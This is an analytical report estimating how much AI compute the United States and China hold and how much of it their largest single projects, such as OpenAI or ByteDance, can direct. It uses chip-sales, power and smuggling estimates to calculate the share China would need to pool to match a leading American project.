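# National AI compute and the compute of the largest single project

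## What a country's AI compute is, and what one project can use of it

In AI, compute means the specialized chips that train and run models, and the work those chips can do in a given time. Analysts often use it to compare countries. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues catalogued about 500 large AI computing systems and found about 75 percent of their total performance in the United States and about 15 percent in China. The catalogue covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, though they think the overall distribution is broadly representative.

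By those shares, America has five times as much AI compute as China, but its leading project may not have five times as much as China's, because nobody directs all of either country's compute. Competing companies hold the chips, rent them to one another, and use many of them for work that has little to do with building more capable AI, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Each country's leading project gets a fraction of the national total, and that fraction can differ a good deal between countries.

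### Chips and the size of a training run

Training and running a modern AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. AI chips have circuits dedicated to that operation and fast memory to keep those circuits supplied with data. They store numbers imprecisely, in 16 or 8 bits, because models still work well at that precision and the chips can do more operations per second. Nvidia is the largest seller of such chips. Google designs its own, called TPUs, as do Amazon (Trainium) and the Chinese company Huawei (Ascend).

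The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Chips differ in speed, so comparing stocks of different chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e) in its *AI Chip Sales* database. The unit is named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A TPUv7 rates about 2.3 times an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second and Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as roughly two thirds of an H100e.

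Epoch AI calls the measure an "imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper", and some of what it omits matters for comparing countries. It doesn't count memory. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and the H100 has 80, though their rated speeds are similar. The measure also omits the links between chips, which must be fast for thousands of chips to train one model. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under American export rules, has the same peak speed as the original but slower memory and slower links. The software that turns a model's code into instructions for a particular chip also affects how much of the rated speed a developer gets. Two stocks with the same H100e count may therefore differ in how much useful work they can do, and the H800 suggests that the count could overstate what China's stock can do.

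Rated speed becomes training compute through a short multiplication:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × rated speed (FLOP per second) × utilization × time (seconds)

Utilization is the fraction of their rated speed that chips achieve in practice. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training on H800s. They assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, because the chips then spend much of their time generating the attempts.

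Colossus, the data center xAI built in Memphis, was the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025. It had 200,000 chips of the H100 generation. Much training uses 16-bit numbers, and at that precision an H100 runs at about 10^15 FLOP per second, half its 8-bit speed. The whole machine therefore had a rated speed of 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. At 30 percent utilization it would deliver 6 × 10^19 FLOP per second, and over sixty days (about 5.2 million seconds) it would complete a training run of roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

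That is a large run even now. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. On the assumptions above, Colossus would need about 19 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays from the company that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the real time would be somewhat longer.

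In principle, a project with a quarter of its rival's chips could finish the same run by taking four times as long. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but it sees economic reasons not to extend a run beyond about nine months. Training for longer can therefore make up for a modest shortage of chips, but hardly for a large one.

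### Owners, users and training runs

A country's compute, a company's compute and the compute used for a model can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, but journalists write about them as if they measured the same thing.

A country's AI compute stock is all the AI compute that its firms and state own. The total is uncertain partly because Epoch AI's sales figures count chips delivered, and a delivered chip may wait months for a building and a power supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts world sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. About 16 million of those were running at that date if chips take one quarter to enter service, and about 12 million if they take two. A firm in one country can also rent a machine in another over the internet, and Pilz and colleagues warn that a supercomputer's location does not establish who uses it.

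The compute a developer uses can differ from the compute it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, probably more than any other developer. Laboratories inside large companies use less compute than their parent companies own. Google owned more AI chips than any other firm, but it rented many to outside customers and kept others for its own products, which left its laboratory, Google DeepMind, with perhaps 1.6 million H100e (plausible range 1.0 to 2.5 million). In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent the whole of the original Colossus site to Anthropic, a rival developer, which gained the use of around 300,000 H100e without owning them. Adding owners' totals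 to users' totals would count such chips twice.

Control matters as well as access. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers. OpenAI earned money from this arrangement for some years but may have had no power to redirect those servers to research. According to Epoch AI, including or excluding such capacity can change the estimate of a developer's compute by 10 to 25 percent. It seems better to exclude it when comparing competing projects, because the relevant measure is project compute, meaning the chips that one development effort can direct to its own training, experiments and use of models.

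Only a small part of a country's AI compute goes into any one training run. Before the final run that produces the released model, developers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. Afterward they need chips for inference, which means running the finished model, mostly for customers but increasingly for their own staff and automated research. Some chips run the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, and some sit idle.

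Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, a tenth of it on final training runs. The share was about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published accounts when they listed in Hong Kong. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of the operations performed would be higher than its share of spending. Three companies are a small sample, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all of them, across two countries and a wide range of budgets.

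The split between research and serving customers varies more. OpenAI used about half of its compute for each in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of it to serve customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Developers have considerable control over the split. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies slow AI development by moving chips out of capabilities research, and gives an example in which that research falls from 64 percent of a developer's compute to 19 percent. A company or government that wanted to speed up development could move chips into research instead, but it would lose revenue that pays for them.

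Rough as they are, these figures allow an estimate of how far a headline total stands from a single run. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e were about 11 percent of a world stock of 16 million. Half of them served research. If final runs still took a tenth of the research budget, as in 2024, they occupied the equivalent of about 90,000 H100e over the year, or half a percent of the world's working AI chips. (A run uses more chips than this while it lasts, and none afterwards.)

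### Automated research and takeoff

Much of the interest in which country's project has more compute comes from the prediction that AI research will soon be automated, meaning that AI systems will do most of the work of improving AI systems, from proposing ideas and writing code to running tests and interpreting results. Many forecasters expect automated AI research to lead to takeoff, the period in which AI capability rises from roughly human level to far above it, because each improved system would be a better researcher than the last.

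According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems are increasingly used to build their successors. The company estimated that AI-driven work took about 12 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company told investors in the autumn that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges that Anthropic has already met it, based on an investigation by METR, the AI evaluation organization where Cotra works.

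A lead might matter more during a takeoff than before it, partly because leads are usually measured in months. If research ran ten times as fast, a project six months behind would be behind by five years of progress at the old pace. The leader would also have better AI researchers to help extend its lead. But a follower could close the gap quickly by stealing or imitating the leader's methods, and progress could slow as the easier improvements run out.

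Chips would still be important even with an unlimited supply of artificial researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers come up with ideas and chips test them, so each limits how useful the other can be. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra research compute a company would buy to keep its faster researchers supplied.

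### The claim about totals and pooling

One claim is that national totals overstate a country's usable lead when many projects divide its compute, and that a country with less compute may come closer to the leader than the totals suggest if it pools chips from several owners into one project. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in 2025 that "AI prowess depends on the amount of compute concentrated in a single project." The group estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced chips and China about 15 percent. It then supposed that China would put 10 of its 15 percentage points into one national project, while the largest American company had 15 to 20 percent of the world total. Under those assumptions, the American advantage falls from 5 to 1 between countries to between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1 between projects.

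The ratio between two countries' largest projects equals the ratio between their national stocks, multiplied by the share of the stock that the largest project uses in the country with more compute, and divided by the same share in the other country. In the example, multiplying the stock ratio of 5 by 20 percent and dividing by 67 percent gives 1.5. A project can be at most as large as its country's stock, which would require pooling every chip the country owns.

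The compute stocks and shares in the formula are estimates, often uncertain by a factor of two. Whether the result measures anything important is also an empirical question. Chips that one owner controls on paper may be in different cities, or be of makes that work badly together. Contracts and politics may also prevent the owner from combining them, or from doing so in time to matter.

The evidence is mixed on whether prowess depends on a project's compute. Copying is probably the best way for a poorer developer to avoid needing chips, yet Epoch AI observes that MiniMax and Z.ai, which can learn from the leaders, still use much more compute on experiments than on final runs. This supports the claim that prowess depends on compute, but it doesn't show how much worse the two firms would have done without it. Most of the recent Claude training runs were modest in size, and some of them advanced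 the frontier, which is evidence against a simple rule that the biggest run wins. It is weaker evidence against a claim about whole projects, because the experiments behind those runs also needed chips. In the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, a thousandfold increase in research talent of the highest quality speeds up progress only 25 times, because the stock of chips for testing ideas stays the same. If that is roughly right, a project's compute would matter more once AI does the research than it does today, but the figure is a modeler's estimate of a situation that no laboratory has yet been in.

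## How AI compute is divided among firms in the United States and China

Companies rarely publish a full count of their AI chips, so the stocks and shares in the formula have to come from sales records, electricity figures, cloud bills and satellite images. This evidence is reasonably good for the leading American developers. China's total is much less certain, and no good public breakdown by company exists.

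### Who owns the chips

At the end of 2025, five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, with nearly 4 million of that in its own TPUs. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million H100e, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to figures relayed by longform.social. Epoch AI puts the five firms' combined share at 63 percent in early 2024, so ownership has become more concentrated.

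These estimates start with chip sellers' revenue. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among the hyperscalers, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Like the sales figures, the count includes chips that are not yet running. The database behind the figures, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, lists rented chips under the cloud company rather than the tenant, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in it.

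Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, and their share had been falling. That figure excludes large quantities of smuggled chips and of chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### What the leading American developers use

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks each range in the table is 90 percent likely to contain the true figure. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI.

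| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Data center power, disclosed by the company |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip stock and a rough guess at the laboratory's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Data center power, as estimated by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip stock and a rough guess at the laboratory's share |
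| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company filings and satellite images |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the large ones. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025. To convert this capacity into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales, and divides by the power each model draws in a server. The main doubt is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment or also cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI gives a 10 percent chance that it includes overheads, in which case the estimate could fall to just over 1 million H100e. But a separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and current rental prices, gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the headline figure.

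The power figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI sent its investors, and a rival might well get this wrong. The figure also fits poorly with cloud spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2025, 42 percent of what OpenAI spent, but 1.4 gigawatts would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI suggests that much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, or that its chips were cheaper, since about half were probably Amazon's. The data centers are another check. Amazon had around 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips (470,000 H100e) running at an Indiana campus it built for Anthropic, and a Mississippi site that Anthropic probably also uses had about 200,000 H100e. Those two sites could account for half of the estimate, and Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total above 1 million H100e seems likely.

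SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company mostly uses chips that its parent, SpaceX, owns at two sites near Memphis. SpaceX has disclosed many of the chip counts, and satellite images help date each phase of construction. The two sites had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI adds about 60,000 for rented and smaller facilities.

Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind accounts for 1.58 million of the 5 million H100e that Google owned. It counts 69 percent of Google's total, or 3.4 million, as installed and running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Part of that half still counts as DeepMind's because it runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the rest, or 46 percent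 overall. It describes this step as "significant guesswork" and would not be surprised by a share anywhere from a third to two thirds. It similarly estimates that about 1.7 million of Meta's 2.3 million H100e were running, and that perhaps half of those served Meta's laboratory while the rest were used to select advertisements and posts for Facebook and Instagram.

The firm that owns the most compute does not necessarily have the largest AI project. Google owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI used, yet its laboratory DeepMind may have had slightly less than OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon are the next largest owners, but Epoch AI judges their own laboratories to be much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. Ranking firms by ownership alone would put Microsoft far above OpenAI.

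The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38 percent of the world's working stock if chips take one quarter to enter service, and about half if they take two quarters.

No comparable estimates exist for the end of 2026, and the order has probably changed. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute during the year, triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion in the second quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025. By the middle of the year SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in Memphis, according to Epoch AI, and roughly 1.1 million remained for its own laboratory after the rental to Anthropic. It then agreed to rent another 280,000 H100e to Google from October. These totals become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI was using in total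 nine months earlier.

### How much compute China has

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, is the most detailed public count. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips inside China and chips elsewhere that Chinese companies use remotely. The table shows the running total as each category is added, as a share of the roughly 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

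| Source of compute | H100e | Running total | Running total as share of world sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 0.46 million | 2% |
| Huawei chips | 0.70 million | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese chips | 0.20 million | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Remote rental | 1.03 million | 2.85 million | 14% |

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI agree about the first two rows. Epoch AI's 5 percent covers Huawei chips and legally imported Nvidia and AMD chips, and ChinaTalk takes most of its numbers for those chips from Epoch AI's data. Their estimates of China's share differ because ChinaTalk also counts the other three rows, which Epoch AI's ownership figures omit and which raise the share from 6 to 14 percent.

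The estimate for legal imports is the most certain, ranging only from 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Nearly half of this compute comes from H20s, which Nvidia designed with slower arithmetic to comply with American export rules. China bought about 1.5 million of them, but each counts as only 0.15 H100e because of the slower arithmetic. The H20 still has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for serving a finished model to users, so for that purpose H100e understates what China bought.

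With Huawei's chips, the error probably runs the other way. One Nvidia GB300 has a little over three times the rated speed of one Huawei Ascend 910C. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that it does eight to ten times as much training work, because training runs on Huawei's chips lose more time to failures and communication between chips. If so, an H100e of Huawei chips does little more than a third of the training work of an H100e of Nvidia's newest chips. Cunningham modeled the two systems rather than testing them side by side, but the estimate matters because it applies to three quarters of the compute that China has made for itself.

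Smuggling is far harder to measure. ChinaTalk used an estimate for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to simulate smuggling in 2025. The result is not very firm, because news of a single case raised the median for the year by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. In that case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

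Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One calculation starts with the nearly 300,000 H100e that prosecutors and journalists have alleged went missing, allows for exaggeration, and assumes that about a quarter of all diversion becomes public. Another multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China by the volume each is likely to handle. These give about 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, respectively. The estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's in large part because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newest and fastest generation. Using Epoch AI's median in the table would raise the compute inside China to about 2 million H100e, or 10 percent of world sales.

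A newer data set supports a similar share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

Remote rental is ChinaTalk's largest category and its least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. The estimate is based on clusters that Chinese companies are known to use, mostly in Southeast Asia, with a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The biggest single uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Epoch AI's ownership data would count any machines Oracle owns there as American, whoever uses them. It makes sense to count such machines as Chinese when measuring compute by user, but they must then be subtracted from the American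 total.

Chinese developers seem able to use this overseas compute for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data back and forth. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story, describes overseas rental as a crucial workaround for Chinese developers who wanted to train cutting-edge models. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on such access, which quickly affected training. Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the gap between its major releases could stretch from six months to more than a year. The compute in the last row of the table may therefore already be shrinking.

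The older figure of 15 percent measures something different from ChinaTalk's 14 percent. Pilz and colleagues counted large systems physically in China in early 2025, using a sample of known machines and excluding compute rented abroad. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who use Epoch AI's data on AI clusters, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because much of the country's infrastructure is opaque. Undercounting would mean that China's true share in early 2025 was even higher, so it cannot explain why later estimates are lower. The drop is probably due to growth outside China. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025, while official Nvidia exports to China paused after the United States restricted the H20 that April. For chips inside China, 15 percent now looks like about 1.5 times the true share.

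The Chinese government publishes its own compute totals in exaflops. One exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, which at 16-bit precision is the rated speed of about a thousand H100s. In *China's AI compute centers*, Tao (2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, or about 0.8 million H100e. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. If that figure also uses 16-bit speeds, it comes to 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside the country. The agreement is encouraging, but the official total would have had to double in six months, and the market research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year. Officials may have started counting more kinds of machines.

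A reasonable estimate for most purposes is that China had about 2 million H100e at home at the end of 2025 and could access perhaps another million abroad. The distinction matters for pooling because the US government can restrict China's access to the compute abroad.

### Who holds China's compute

Epoch AI puts all Chinese buyers in a single category and leaves a breakdown for future work. ChinaTalk divides the chips by where they came from, which doesn't show who uses them. There is no good public figure in H100e for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, the state telecom operators or the computing centers backed by local governments. The available evidence is partial and covers electricity, spending and particular sites.

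ByteDance is probably the largest user of data center capacity in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centers in the country, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, and finds that the largest hyperscaler leases a fifth of it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026), identifies that company as ByteDance, ahead of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. ByteDance is still adding capacity, including an order for about 500 megawatts from Vnet, according to *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance* (Cao and Cai, 2026).

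A fifth of the country's data center power is not necessarily a fifth of its AI compute, because data centers also store videos and run ordinary software. The same survey lists 56 gigawatts for the United States, so China has over 40 percent as much data center power but only around 14 percent as much AI compute. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* gives a figure of 40 gigawatts for the end of 2026, with 39 percent of that used for AI and other high-performance computing.

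Spending figures are no easier to convert into compute. Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI* relays a report that ByteDance spent 85 billion yuan, or about $12 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2025. That would buy about 145,000 H100e at the price per unit of rated speed that Chinese buyers paid for the slow H20, or about 670,000 at the price of the faster servers in the Supermicro case. The range can't be narrowed much without knowing which chips ByteDance bought and how many were for use abroad. The company also buys from Huawei and Cambricon and designs its own chips, and Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reports that a growing share of its budget goes to domestic suppliers.

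Satellite images have so far linked little of this compute to particular buildings. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with about 123,000 H100e of compute, probably from Huawei chips. It lists ByteDance as the campus's owner and user but marks both attributions as speculative.

The best evidence of how much compute Alibaba and Tencent have is their budgets. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and Alibaba's planned overseas spending on Nvidia hardware was larger, according to AsiaOne's sources. Both are now moving part of that money to Chinese chips, which are in short supply. Because these are plans for future purchases, they suggest a ranking (ByteDance, then Alibaba, then Tencent) but don't show the size of any firm's existing stock.

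Huawei made about three quarters of China's domestic AI compute, but it sells chips to many of the other companies covered here, and it is unknown how many it keeps for its own models and cloud customers. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's biggest site. That would be roughly 80,000 H100e.

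DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, seems to have relatively little compute. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 meeting with investors, its founder reportedly said that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he compared to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That would be about 10,000 H100e, less than 1 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Cunningham believes that DeepSeek also has Nvidia hardware, which it still reserves for its most important training runs. Meituan, mainly a food delivery company, says it trained a model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham infers from the memory limits Meituan described that these were probably comparable to Huawei's older 910B, which would make them equivalent to about 17,000 H100e. Meituan's cluster shows that China's chips are not all going to a few national champions.

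Local governments spread China's AI chips further. Tao reports that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centers, with technology firms and state-owned enterprises leading the work, but does not say how the centers are divided among owners. Many of the sites in western China still do general computing and storage, so even a full list of sites would not show how many AI chips they hold.

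### Comparing the two countries

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest user's share of the national stock. If 72 percent of the world's 16 million working H100e were in the United States, the American stock was about 11.5 million, and OpenAI used 15 percent of it. OpenAI's share would be 20 percent if there were a two-quarter delay in installing chips.

The same calculation for China requires some guesses. If ByteDance's share of the AI compute inside China equals its share of data center power, it has a fifth. Like Meta, ByteDance uses AI chips to recommend videos and place advertisements as well as to build general models. If half of its chips are used for general models, its AI project has about 10 percent of the compute in the country. Renting compute abroad could raise that share. If ByteDance used half of all the remote compute in ChinaTalk's count, the company would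 have about 30 percent of the combined domestic and remote total, and its AI project would have about 15 percent.

On these assumptions, the leading project's share is about the same in both countries, or somewhat smaller in China. The shares of the leading companies are similar too, with Google's holdings equal to about 35 percent of the compute in the United States and ByteDance probably holding 20 to 30 percent of China's. The Chinese numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because ByteDance may have bought many more AI chips than estimated from its electricity use, or may use most of them for TikTok and its Chinese sister app. But there is little evidence that China has already made up for its smaller stock of compute by concentrating it. The difference has probably widened in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the rest of the industry while ByteDance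 and its Chinese rivals were facing the loss of machines they rented abroad.

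## How much a poorer country must pool to match a richer rival's largest project

If the leading projects in the United States and China use similar shares of their countries' compute, the projects' compute differs by about the same ratio as the countries'. China could narrow the gap by pooling more of its chips in one project. How much it would need to pool depends on the size of the largest American project and on how much of China's compute a single project could use.

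### The break-even pooling share

A project's compute is the product of three numbers:

project compute = national stock × share under one direction × usable fraction

The usable fraction accounts for chips that aren't yet installed in a data center, run worse software than the rival's, or can't be taken off their current work. It equals 1 if an average H100e in the poorer country's stock would contribute as much to the pooled project as an H100e contributes to the richer country's largest project.

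The poorer country draws level when its project has as much compute as the richer country's leader. Setting the two equal and solving for the share under one direction gives the break-even pooling share:

break-even pooling share = compute of the richer country's leader ÷ (poorer country's stock × usable fraction)

Suppose the richer country's largest project has 2 million H100e and the poorer country has 4 million in total, of which 80 percent is usable. To match the project, the poorer country must pool 2 ÷ 3.2, or about 63 percent, of its usable compute. If the project has more compute than the poorer country's usable total, pooling cannot close the gap, and the country needs more chips or a way to get more out of those it has.

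The richer country's total matters only because it affects the size of that country's largest project. Even if it can use every chip it has, a country with a fifth of its rival's chips can match the rival's largest project only if that project has no more than a fifth of the rival's chips. Under the shares assumed in the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China has 15 percent of the world's chips and would need all of them to match an American project with 15 percent. It could not match one with 20 percent.

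### China against OpenAI at the end of 2025

OpenAI was probably the largest American project at the end of 2025, with about 1.7 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that China had 2.8 million H100e, so China would have had to pool 61 percent of its compute (1.7 ÷ 2.8) to match OpenAI. That is roughly twice the share that ByteDance, probably China's largest user, may have had. The required share is 94 percent at the low end of ChinaTalk's range (1.8 million) and 35 percent at the high end (4.8 million).

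The middle of the range has some independent support. A second ChinaTalk author, Nick Corvino, estimated the total from the compute needed to train and serve China's models, and got nearly the same figure before the two compared results. But ChinaTalk would be "shocked" if the figure were very precise, and OpenAI's compute is uncertain too. If China's stock is held at 2.8 million H100e, Epoch AI's range for OpenAI of 1.25 to 2.19 million gives a break-even share of 45 to 78 percent. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, a 90 percent range for the share runs from about a third of China's stock to nearly all of it.

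OpenAI may not have the largest project. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges up to 2.55 million H100e, and China would need 91 percent of its stock to match that. The best estimate for OpenAI alone is therefore probably a little low as an estimate of the largest project.

Of the 2.8 million H100e, about 1.8 million were in China, and China would have to pool 93 percent of those to equal OpenAI. By Epoch AI's ownership figures, Chinese companies had about 1 million H100e, just over 5 percent of the world's 20 million. Pooling all of them would give China about 60 percent of OpenAI's compute. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would bring China almost exactly level with OpenAI. If the number smuggled was 1.6 million, the top of the range, China would have to pool 65 percent of the combined total to match OpenAI. Whether a pool of chips inside China could have matched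 OpenAI depends largely on how many chips smugglers brought in.

The national ratio can mislead even for the lowest of these stocks. The five American hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, 14 times as much as all Chinese companies combined. But OpenAI used the equivalent of an eighth of the hyperscalers' chips. If Chinese companies had pooled all their compute, OpenAI's would have been only about 1.7 times as large.

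These comparisons set OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e, which were running, against ChinaTalk's total for China, which includes chips that are awaiting installation or have burned out. Epoch AI estimates that 60 to 80 percent of the world's chips are running. If the same was true of the chips inside China, and all of the rented chips were running, China had 2.1 to 2.5 million working H100e and the break-even share was 68 to 80 percent. The true adjustment is probably smaller. Many of the world's chips were new because sales were growing quickly, whereas legal Nvidia exports to China paused in April, so buyers there had months to install what they had.

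### Software, customers and rented chips

The table varies the usable stock and holds OpenAI's compute at 1.7 million H100e. The discounts are rough, and the 30 percent for other uses is only an illustration.

| Assumption | China's usable compute (H100e) | Break-even share of usable compute |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in ChinaTalk's count | 2.8 million | 61% |
| Chinese-made chips do 35% of their rated training work | 2.2 million | 77% |
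| 30% of compute stays in other uses | 2.0 million | 87% |
| No rented chips | 1.8 million | 93% |
| No rented chips, and Chinese-made chips at 35% | 1.2 million | 138% |
| All three deductions | 0.9 million | about 200% |
| Serving models only, with each H20 counted as an H100 | 4.1 million | 42% |

The 35 percent comes from Cunningham's comparison of Huawei's chips with Nvidia's newest generation, which made up most of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025. Extending it to every Chinese make is a guess, but the direction of the adjustment is well supported. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to fall short of their rated speed because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Some of the smuggled Nvidia chips may also be hard to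 use in large clusters because Nvidia won't service them.

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* relays the argument of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China already has enough compute for frontier AI, because AI is a parallel computing problem and a developer with weaker chips can use four or ten times as many. This is a good argument for a single company that can buy more chips, but a weaker one for a whole country, because the break-even calculation already includes every chip the country has. If the country must pool 93 percent of its compute before any discount for software, it has hardly any chips left to make up for the discount.

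The last row of the table is the main exception to the unfavorable results for China. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 0.22 million H100e, but their fast memory suits them to serving models. Counting each as a full H100 adds about 1.3 million to China's total. OpenAI's total would change much less, because its newer Nvidia chips improved on the H100 by similar factors in memory speed and arithmetic. A pooled Chinese project would therefore compare better with OpenAI at running many AI researchers than at training the model they run on.

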